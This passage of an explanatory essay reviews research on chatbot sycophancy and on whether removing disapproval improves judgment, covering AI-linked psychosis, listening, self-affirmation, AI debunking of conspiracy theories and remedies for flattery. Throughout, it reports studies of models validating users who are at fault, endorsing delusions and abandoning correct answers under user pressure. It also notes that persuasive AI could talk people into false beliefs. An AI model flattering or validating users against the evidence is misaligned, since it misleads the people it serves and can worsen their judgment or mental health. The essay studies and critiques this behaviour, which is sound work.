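The Human Line Project's count can't be used to calculate a rate either. It includes only cases the project has heard about, and some of them could be coincidences. If, for illustration, 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, then 100 million chatbot users would have 20,000 such episodes a year even if chatbots were harmless. Some of those people would discuss their delusions with a chatbot, so a few hundred cases could occur without AI causing any of them. AI could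 equally be causing thousands of cases, with the project having heard of only a few.

For the same reason, it is unclear how often isolation contributes. Torres cut ties with his family after he began to spiral, but others may turn to a chatbot because they are already isolated. Someone who becomes psychotic may withdraw from friends and family whether or not a chatbot encourages it.

Chat logs can help show whether a user voiced a delusion before the chatbot endorsed it. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by researchers at UCSF and Stanford to compare patients' logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. To find out whether validation caused the illness, the researchers would also need logs from people who used a chatbot just as heavily and stayed well. If those people received as much validation as the patients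 did, validation alone couldn't explain why only the patients became ill.

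## When does removing disapproval improve judgment?

Fear of disapproval can keep people from mentioning their mistakes and make them defend a view instead of examining it. Removing the disapproval often helps with the first problem and sometimes with the second. But a validating chatbot also tells people that their view is right, which nobody did in the experiments where people became more open-minded.

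The best argument for less disapproval is that even a good adviser can't help with problems people are afraid to tell him about. By the earlier figures, the woman judges 150 of 200 quarrels correctly if she tells her friend about all of them, but only 125 if she dreads his reaction and tells him about half. The chatbot that flatters in 30% of its replies is a worse judge than the friend, but she gets 135 right if she tells it about every quarrel and adopts its verdicts. She therefore judges more quarrels correctly with that chatbot whenever fear makes her hide more than three in ten from her friend. A chatbot that always approves can't help her this way, however much she tells it.

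### What people tell a machine

In 2014, Gale Lucas, a social psychologist at the University of Southern California, and her colleagues tested whether people hide less from a machine. They recruited 239 adults for a clinical interview with a computer-generated character designed to build rapport. They told some participants that a person controlled the character and others that it was fully automated. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and tried less to look good, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*. USC Today reported that they were also more honest about their symptoms, even embarrassing ones.

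*It's Only a Computer*, a companion paper by the same team (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues), separates the effect of who people believed was operating the character from the effect of who actually was. The team found that whether a person or a program actually operated it affected only how usable people considered the system. People held back less when they believed they were talking to a computer, even if a person was operating it. They opened up because they thought nobody was listening, so the character didn't have to approve of anything they said.

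Many people now take embarrassing questions to chatbots. According to the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 18% of US adults said in June 2026 that they used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. That is about half of those who used chatbots for health. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, described in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 18% of recent users of AI for health advice said they had turned to it because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Gallup's figure is a share of users, so it is much lower than the comparable Pew figure of about half.

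Interviews give a better idea of what these people ask. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a closeted participant asked a chatbot, instead of a friend, how sexual orientation might change after transitioning. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes women using a chatbot to learn about menstrual health. Older relatives had warned one participant that sanitary pads could harm her married life, and a chatbot user said the chatbot had helped her by rejecting such myths. In a family like this, the relatives whose disapproval keeps a woman from asking are also the source of the false belief, so she could learn more by avoiding them.

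Not everyone would rather confide in a chatbot than in a person. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 of 64 people said they would rather disclose some topics to a chatbot, six preferred a person, and 44 saw no great difference.

By contrast, *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people said they would be less willing to disclose a symptom to a chatbot than to a doctor. The 373 participants imagined a mental health consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. The wording was the same for everyone, but some imagined a doctor in the room, some a doctor typing, and some a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in the room, 4.23 with the doctor typing and 3.85 with the chatbot.

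The last two figures don't differ significantly, and the comparison between them is weak. Participants who had supposedly been chatting with a doctor mostly thought they had been chatting with a machine, rating that statement 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7. People were also predicting what they would do, whereas Lucas's participants were actually interviewed. Even if a chatbot spares someone a listener's disapproval, admitting to hallucinations can have serious consequences if a stranger later reads the conversation. Some participants in *I had nobody to turn to* hid their identity from chatbots because they feared the wrong people could get their data.

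What people do after confiding in an AI matters as much as what they tell it. In the West Health survey, 46% of people who had used AI for health information said it made them more confident about talking to a doctor or asking questions. Among recent users, 84% still saw a health provider, while 14% skipped a visit they would otherwise have made. This looks more encouraging than Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people felt they had discussed a personal matter enough after one conversation with a sycophantic AI. The difference may be that a patient still needs someone to examine her or write a prescription, while someone who wanted sympathy may already have received it from the AI.

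More disclosure improves the woman's judgment only if the reply depends on what she discloses. Suppose she admits to the chatbot, but not to her friend, that her brother had reminded her twice that week about the move. The reminders make it more likely that she was at fault, so a candid adviser would take them into account. A chatbot that was going to approve anyway would give the same reply as if she had never mentioned them.

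### Listening without agreeing

Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro (2017) proposed that an attentive, empathetic and nonjudgmental listener makes a speaker less anxious and therefore less defensive. The speaker then notices contradictions in her own views, and those views become less extreme. Four laboratory experiments, reported in *I am aware of my inconsistencies but can tolerate them*, supported the idea across a range of topics. Listening raised awareness of contradictions most among socially anxious people, as one would expect if it works by reducing the fear of being judged.

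If the friend lets her talk, the woman might complain that her brother only takes from her, and then hear herself mention the weekend he spent fixing her car. She would have found a problem with her own story without anyone contradicting her.

Good listening also differs from validation in its effect on certainty. *The Listener Sets the Tone* (2018) distinguishes being clear about what one thinks from being convinced that it is correct. The researchers predicted that good listening would increase clarity but not that conviction, partly because speakers don't take being listened to well as a sign that others agree with them. In the *Science* experiments, by contrast, people who read validating replies felt considerably more in the right than people who read critical ones.

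Most of the early listening experiments involved no disagreement. *Listening to understand* describes four later experiments that varied the quality of listening between people who disagreed. DeMarree, Chang and colleagues review the wider research and conclude that good listening leads to clearer, more nuanced and less extreme views, but they call for more work on why.

Less extreme views aren't always more accurate. If the woman is rightly certain that she broke a promise, an hour of seeing both sides could make her less sure of it. Listening is most likely to help people who are more confident than their evidence justifies, and they are also the people a validating chatbot could harm most.

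### Changing minds at the front door

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested a nonjudgmental approach on people with firm opinions. In the first of three experiments in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019), canvassers knocked on doors in Tennessee and California to talk about unauthorized immigrants. They reached 2,374 voters, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to one of three conversations.

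In the full version, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion and listened without criticizing it, however hostile. The two exchanged stories about immigrants they knew and about a time when someone had shown them compassion. The canvasser then addressed common misconceptions and gave their own reasons for supporting more welcoming policies. The short version left out the exchange of stories but kept the arguments. The third conversation, used for comparison, was a brief chat about something else.

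The researchers surveyed participants three times afterward, the last time an average of about four and a half months later. Across these surveys, the full version had shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations and the short version by 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. People in the full group strongly supported 33% of the welcoming policies, compared with 29% in the comparison group. That is a small change, but it came from a conversation of about 11 minutes with a stranger, on a subject where few methods have had any lasting effect.

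The full version added both the stories and the nonjudgmental exchange, and it lasted about six minutes longer, so the experiment can't show whether people changed their minds because nobody judged them, because of the stories, or because of the extra time.

*Listen for a change?* describes an experiment that separates them. Trained canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about the same subject with 1,485 people. The researchers randomly decided whether each canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practiced high-quality nonjudgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice for at least five weeks. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the issue more carefully, but the story reduced prejudice just as much without it.

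This is a serious problem for the theory that people resist evidence mainly because they feel judged. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) also tried to separate the effects of different parts of the pair's earlier conversations, and its results favor "perspective-getting", or hearing about another person's experience. The theory survives in a weaker form, though. The canvassers who didn't practice good listening weren't scolding anyone, so the experiment compared warm attention with ordinary conversation, not with disapproval. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a person who feels judged in everyday life can leave before hearing the story.

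In the woman's case, the story corresponds to her brother's account of the morning he spent waiting for her with no van. Her friend can pass it on kindly or bluntly, but these experiments suggest that the account matters more than how her friend tells it. In the live chat experiment, the validating AI rarely raised the other person's point of view.

### Praise for something else

Self-affirmation theory predicts that approval can make people more receptive to unwelcome evidence if the approval concerns a different subject. The theory holds that people defend a belief partly because their self-worth depends on it, and can give it up more easily when they are reminded of other reasons to think well of themselves.

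In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) gave students with strong views on the death penalty a four-page scientific report arguing against those views. Before reading it, half of the 72 students in the first study wrote about a personal quality they valued, such as a sense of humor. The others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. The first group responded more favorably to the report overall, but their attitudes toward the death penalty changed no more than the others' did.

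The second study used a stronger treatment. Eighty students took a test of "social perceptiveness", and an experimenter told about half of them, chosen by coin toss, that they had scored in the top 5%. After reading the report, 61.9% of the praised students moved at least two points toward it on a seven-point scale, as did 39.5% of the others. In a third study, on abortion, affirmed students were more critical of a debater who shared their opinion and less confident in the opinion itself.

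The praise in the second study was false, since the experimenter gave it without regard to the student's answers. The praised students rated their own perceptiveness about a point higher than the others did, but the praise also made them more willing to change their minds about the death penalty. Flattery can therefore inflate people's opinion of themselves while making them more open-minded about another subject.

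The evidence is fragile. The percentages correspond to 26 of 42 students and 15 of 38, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if one fewer of the praised students had moved two points. Larger replications by Hanselman and colleagues (2017) and by Protzko and Aronson (2016) raised doubts about how consistently self-affirmation works, although they tested its effect on school grades, not on openness to evidence. *Affirmed yet unaware* (Sherman, 2009) lists studies in which self-affirmation made people less open-minded in a negotiation or led them to think less deeply.

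Being more open to persuasion also doesn't guarantee better judgment. Cohen and colleagues made up the reports they gave students. Supporters of the death penalty read that murder rates rose after states adopted it, and opponents read that they fell. Affirmed students on both sides were more easily persuaded by this false data, which would be an improvement only if the data had been real. The canvassing has the same limitation, because a moving story can persuade people of something false.

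Cohen and colleagues also distinguish affirmation from high self-esteem. In earlier studies, people with high self-esteem were often harder to persuade, presumably because they trusted their own beliefs more. That may help explain why the validating chatbots in Rathje, Ye and colleagues' experiments didn't make people more open-minded. Those chatbots also led people to rate themselves more highly, but they did so while agreeing with them about gun control or abortion. A chatbot that praises the woman for canceling gives her another reason to defend the cancellation, but one that reminded her that she is a good friend and a hard worker might make it easier for her to admit that she had let her brother down.

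### When correction backfires

Correction sometimes makes people worse, which gives some support to the case against disapproval. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 paper by the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined 607 results covering 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical person above about 66% of those who got none. But it lowered performance in more than a third of cases.

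Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and harms when it directs attention to the self. This fits the advice that the friend should talk about the broken promise and not about the woman's character. However, they found no evidence that news of failure and news of success differ in their average effects, so their results don't support replacing criticism with praise. Praise such as "you're such a caring sister" draws attention to the self as much as "you're selfish" does.

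When someone is corrected in public, other people can see it. For *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. Automated accounts that looked human then replied politely that the story might not be true and linked to a fact-check. Over the next 24 hours, the news sources these users retweeted became about 1% less accurate and just over 1% more partisan, and the language in their retweets became about 3% more toxic, according to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*.

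David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested that being corrected in public had shifted people's attention from accuracy to social concerns such as embarrassment. The effects were slightly larger when the correction seemed to come from someone in the user's own party, so hostility between parties doesn't explain them. But the effects were small and appeared only in retweets, which take little thought, and not in posts people wrote themselves.

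This doesn't mean that being corrected made people believe the false stories more firmly. Nieman Lab's *Someone wrong on the internet?* (2021) notes that researchers have found little evidence of that effect. A person can accept that one story was false and still be careless about the next.

A larger study of the same platform, now called X, found neither general harm nor general improvement. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) examined public notes that volunteers attach to misleading posts. A note appears only if contributors who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, so it is closer to independent feedback than most criticism is. The team followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared and compared them with accounts whose posts had notes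 proposed but never shown.

After a first note, the number of original posts changed by -0.1% (95% confidence interval -2.7% to 2.6%), and the number of misleading posts did not change significantly. But the quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material posted 10.2% more afterward. The notes were not assigned at random, and the researchers measured posts, not beliefs. Even so, a correction can seemingly be public, well founded and accepted by people on both sides without improving the person who receives it.

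Chuai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which explaining why a post had been removed reduced later violations, while temporary bans led people to post more, and worse, material. These findings come from different studies, but they match the distinction between what the woman's friend can tell her and how he can punish her. She could lose the punishment without becoming much less accurate, as long as she still got the explanation.

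### Accepting a person without endorsing a claim

In the experiments where people became more open-minded, someone made them feel accepted without supporting the disputed view, and they also had a reason to reconsider it.

| | How people came to feel accepted | What happened to the disputed view | What gave them a reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good listening | Attention and interest | The listener didn't endorse it | Contradictions in what they said |
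| Canvassing | No criticism of their opinions | The canvasser argued against it | Stories about other people |
| Self-affirmation | A reminder of an unrelated strength | A report argued against it | The report |
| Validating AI | Warmth and sympathy | The AI endorsed it | Usually nothing |

People in the first three rows also did much of the reasoning themselves. The canvassers, for instance, asked questions that led voters to work out what a story implied, and reported afterward that voters often persuaded themselves to change their position. A validating chatbot reasons for the user and reaches the conclusion she started with, so she gets the acceptance in the second column but little of what produced the benefit.

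Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment supports this reading, since users could feel accepted by either AI but were more willing to reconcile after talking to the critical one. It did not test a warm AI that left the verdict to the user.

Ordinary chatbots often decline to give a verdict, and a reply that only calls the woman's exhaustion understandable looks a lot like good listening. Yet Cheng and colleagues say that people often take neutral replies as approval, whereas speakers in the listening research didn't take attention as agreement. This may be because those speakers were describing their views, while the woman has asked whether she was wrong, and sympathy alone sounds like an answer of "no."

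A listener who doesn't judge probably helps some people more than others. The effects of listening were strongest in socially anxious people, and someone who thinks she is beyond repair may need to feel accepted before she can face what she did. A person who already feels entitled to cancel probably gains less, because she has little fear of being judged.

In the three-week trial, people who used the neutral AI ended up no humbler than those who used the sycophantic one, which suggests that neutrality alone may not be enough to increase humility.

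## Can an AI correct people without social pressure?

If people change their minds because of what a critic tells them, an AI could correct them without shaming them, and its arguments should work as long as they contain relevant facts. But if people mainly respond to the risk that the critic will think less of them, an AI's arguments should have little effect however good the facts are, because a chatbot's opinion of a user doesn't affect the user's standing with anyone they know. The same arguments should then work better when people believe they come from a person.

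Researchers have tested these predictions mainly on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers discuss their own theories with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theories. Belief fell by about a fifth and was still lower two months later. This was surprising because, according to an influential view, people hold such theories to meet psychological needs and so resist evidence against them.

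The result counted against the idea that correction needs a social penalty, since the AI had no power over anyone's reputation. But it didn't show which part of the conversation had changed people's minds. The researchers had described the AI as neutral, which might have influenced them, and its long, polite replies might have made people feel respected or worn them down.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

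In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the AI. The first of two experiments had 1,290 participants, whose initial confidence averaged about 82. The table shows six of that experiment's eight versions.

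| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

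Only the last version did significantly worse than the standard one. In it, the AI still said the theory was false, but it mostly appealed to feelings. Nine in ten of its opening messages acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. This is fairly close to disapproval without reasons, and it had little effect. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points even among people who had only chatted about something unrelated, so the appeals may account for just two or three points of the 3.8-point drop.

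That doesn't mean a friend's disappointment is equally weak, because the friend can act on it. The other rows also don't show that framing is irrelevant, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect.

The second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the back-and-forth mattered. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 11.8 for a single message tailored to the person's reasons. After allowing for the unrelated chats, Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true share could be as low as 58%. This suggests that people can learn from a critic without much of a relationship.

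If social rewards held these beliefs in place, people whose friends and relatives shared them should have been harder to persuade. The researchers found no reliable evidence that they were. Even among the quarter of participants whose friends and relatives agreed with them most, the full conversation lowered belief by about seven points more than the unrelated chats did.

It also made little difference whether people thought they were talking to a machine. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarizes a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, with nearly 1,000 participants, in which the AI's arguments worked whether it was presented as an AI or as a human expert. If fear of a person's bad opinion had been a large part of the effect, the human label should have helped. But this is a weak test of what a friend or brother could do, because participants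 had no relationship with the anonymous expert to lose.

*Just the Facts* pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that those who trusted AI more changed their minds somewhat more. Participants who were fairly distrustful of AI still shifted their views by about 11 points, so deference to AI can't be the main explanation either.

### Where the arguments fell short

Most believers still believed after the conversation. In the second experiment, average confidence was 66 after the full conversation, and 23% of those who had started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. An AI that corrects the woman this well might make her less sure that her brother is manipulative without changing her mind.

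The effect also shrinks when there are few facts to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). People's belief in their own theories about the events fell about seven points more after talking with an AI about them than after an unrelated chat, roughly half the effect on older theories in *Just the Facts*. A static list of the known facts had less effect than the conversation on most measures, probably because it didn't address each person's reasons.

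Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and pointing out that a gap in the record isn't proof of a plot. This lowered belief in a conspiracy but didn't raise trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there hardly was one yet.

The lesson also didn't reliably carry over to new events. Two months later, people who had discussed the Trump shooting with the AI had about half the odds that others did of believing the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. But people who had discussed Kirk's death were no less likely than others to suspect a conspiracy behind a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later. Even if the woman accepts that she was wrong about the move, she may be just as sure of herself in the next quarrel.

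Her quarrel is more like the Trump shooting than the moon landing. An AI can tell someone who doubts the landing that a rod along the top edge of the Apollo flag held it out without any wind. It can't tell her about the van, but it can ask whether her brother had any other help. Cheng and colleagues recommend such follow-up questions in the ELEPHANT paper, but they cite evidence that models are poor at asking them and warn that a chatbot that demanded evidence for everything would be tiresome to use.

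### Do people notice flattery and mark it down?

A chatbot can correct only people who are willing to use it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested how people rate a more candid chatbot, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the default version had none of these instructions.

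The first two columns of the table come from automated tests, and the last comes from conversations with people.

| Version | Correct answers after a simulated user pressed for a wrong one | Conflicts in which it cleared both parties | Discussions that left people less confident in their opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% | 14% |
| Default | 60% | 25% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 41% | 7% |
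| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 63% | 10% |

All four versions of the model scored 53% or 54% on a general knowledge test with no user pressure, so the instructions changed how it handled disagreement but not its knowledge.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policies, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version lower than the default by 0.8 points for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly differently from the default. They hadn't seen the factual tests, so these ratings don't mean they knowingly chose wrong answers.

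These ratings measure approval, and people might notice flattery without minding it. Yu and Rau had about 1,000 participants read replies written at five levels of validation and rate how sycophantic they were. The ratings rose with the level of validation. One item asked whether the AI would have agreed with them even if they had clearly been in the wrong, which is very nearly a question about its likelihood ratio. People can evidently answer that question when a researcher asks it, but nobody asks it in an ordinary conversation.

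Yu and Rau's participants also trusted lavish praise less, but Naveed and Fain's trusted even the strongly sycophantic version about as much as the default. This may be because that version was instructed to agree and give way rather than praise users lavishly, and agreement is harder to recognize as flattery.

It isn't clear whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its manner, since its instructions changed both. In *Just the Facts*, an AI instructed to inform and not persuade became much less warm, but it changed people's minds about as much as before. Warmth may therefore affect whether people like a chatbot more than whether they learn from it. If so, a company could make a candid chatbot friendly without weakening its corrections.

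A chatbot's tone can also bring back some of the pressure that a machine is supposed to avoid. In interviews for *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, many participants said they felt respected and could talk about smoking without being judged. But a few who had used a confrontational version felt coerced, even though they had nothing to lose socially. Some people may therefore care more about a chatbot's opinion than they rationally should.

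The objective version was accurate, but it had little measurable benefit for its users. People changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of discussions with each of the four versions. They were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective version than after talking to the default, but the overall difference among the versions narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no standard for who was right about the workweek, so a loss of confidence might have been an improvement or a mistake.

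In a second study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them after feedback. Those with the objective version added about 15 words per email, and those with the default added about nine, but the final emails were equally good. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit.

### Comparing the remedies

In the ELEPHANT tests, Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of making models less sycophantic. The next table covers Reddit posts whose writers had been at fault. Compared with human commenters, the first two columns of figures show how much more often, in percentage points, the model validated the writer and accepted the writer's framing. Negative numbers mean less often. The last column gives the share of two-sided conflicts in which the model cleared both parties.

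| Remedy (model) | Extra validation | Extra acceptance of framing | Cleared both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be less sycophantic when appropriate (GPT-4o) | 76 → 92 | 34 → -43 | – |
| Retelling the story in the third person (GPT-4o) | 76 → 32 | 34 → 41 | 40% → 35% |
| Asking for two opposite perspectives (GPT-4o) | – | 34 → 16 | – |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity toward truthfulness (Llama 70B) | 51 → 12 | 40 → 26 | 67% → 62% |
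| Training against unwarranted validation (Llama 8B) | 58 → -3 | 35 → 23 | – |

Instructions had erratic effects on GPT-4o, which seemed to apply them to every post or to none. As a result, it validated people even more while rejecting framings that human commenters had accepted. Naveed and Fain had better results with a newer model and more detailed instructions. Their objective version accepted the user's framing in 20% of replies, compared with 50% for the default. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, chatbots told to disagree also moderated people's political views. But telling a chatbot to challenge everything isn't ideal, since random examples worked better than deliberate disconfirmation in the number puzzle.

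Retelling the story in the third person sharply reduced validation but slightly increased acceptance of the user's framing. That makes sense if the retelling removes cues about which person to please but still gives the model only one side of the story. If the woman writes that "a sister canceled because she was exhausted and her controlling brother exploded," she has hidden which sibling she is without making the account fairer.

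Asking for opposite perspectives targets this weakness and halved the excess. It also resembles what worked in the canvassing experiments, where another person's story changed minds. But the chatbot has to invent the brother's side. Cheng and colleagues also caution that people may not want two opposing views on a sensitive subject.

Training worked best on validation. The researchers rewarded a small model for affirming people when human advisers had done so and for holding back when they hadn't. It then validated the writers of posts it hadn't seen about as often as people did. But training aimed at framing barely worked. Anthropic's newer training on relationship scenarios coincided with a halving of sycophancy, so the approach may also help larger models. Making a model more truthful isn't enough, since a Llama model adjusted for truthfulness still cleared both parties in 62% of conflicts.

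All the figures in this table describe what models wrote, not what people believed after reading it.

The evidence that warnings help is weaker. When the researchers in *Just the Facts* told people that the AI would try to change their minds, its effect fell by less than two points, a drop that could be due to chance. The warning's weakness did no harm when the AI's facts were good, but a similar warning on a flattering chatbot might have just as little effect. Mayer and colleagues warned students about altered scores, but the students still gave the scores they distrusted about half the usual weight.

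Myra Cheng advises against letting AI replace conversations with people, according to WYSU's *AI's a suck up* (2026). Her advice has not been tested as a remedy, but it is the only one here that could get the woman the news about the van. A chatbot could help by ending with a question she could ask her brother instead of a judgment of him. That might also counter the feeling of having talked enough, which Ibrahim and colleagues found after a single sycophantic conversation.

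On this evidence, training is the most promising way to change what chatbots say about quarrels. The best-supported way to change people's beliefs is to give them specific facts that address their own reasons. In a quarrel, most of those facts have to come from the other person.

### Objections to a correcting AI

An AI that is good at changing minds can also change them for the worse. The 2024 experiment's researchers warned, according to MIT Sloan, that the same technology could talk people into conspiracy theories. They had instructed the AI to disagree, so its disagreement wasn't evidence that participants were wrong, and participants had to judge the facts it gave them. They could look up a claim about the Apollo flag, but the woman can't look up whether a considerate sister would have canceled. If her brother really is manipulative, a confident AI that urges her to apologize could do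 more harm than one that flatters her.

This is a reason for the AI to give checkable facts and questions instead of verdicts, not a reason to prefer validation.

A second worry is that one AI could impose a single set of norms on millions of people. Training against sycophancy needs a standard for when approval is warranted, and Cheng and colleagues used judgments from Reddit, which they acknowledge reflect Western and particularly American norms. A model trained on those judgments might give people everywhere the same answer about whether a tired sister owes her brother an apology, even where families see it differently.

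A group can also become less accurate when everyone in it relies on the same AI, even if the AI is a better judge than any of them. Suppose five friends each judge quarrels correctly 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all five instead repeat the verdict of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. Each friend has become more accurate, but anyone who asks all five and follows the majority now gets worse advice. Real friends share some mistakes, which would make this loss smaller.

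A user who prefers praise can switch to another chatbot. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, 54.6% of people most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version. Suppose a candid chatbot judges quarrels as well as the woman's friend does. If 54.6% of its users leave for one that always approves, the average across all of them falls from 150 correct judgments in 200 to about 123. The earlier chatbot that flatters in 30% of its replies would average 135 if it kept all its users. A company that wants to improve its users' judgment might therefore do more good with a chatbot that sometimes flatters, at least if more than 30% of users would abandon the candid one.

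The conspiracy experiments largely avoided this problem because their participants had signed up for a survey and had a reason to finish it. Even so, in the second experiment, 5% of those assigned to the full conversation dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with fewer than 1% of those who got a single message.

People seem to be persuaded mostly by facts, but they have to stay in the conversation long enough to hear them. Social pressure may still help keep them there. Someone can close a chatbot that annoys them and lose nothing, but if they walk out on a friend, they may have to explain themselves the next time the two meet.
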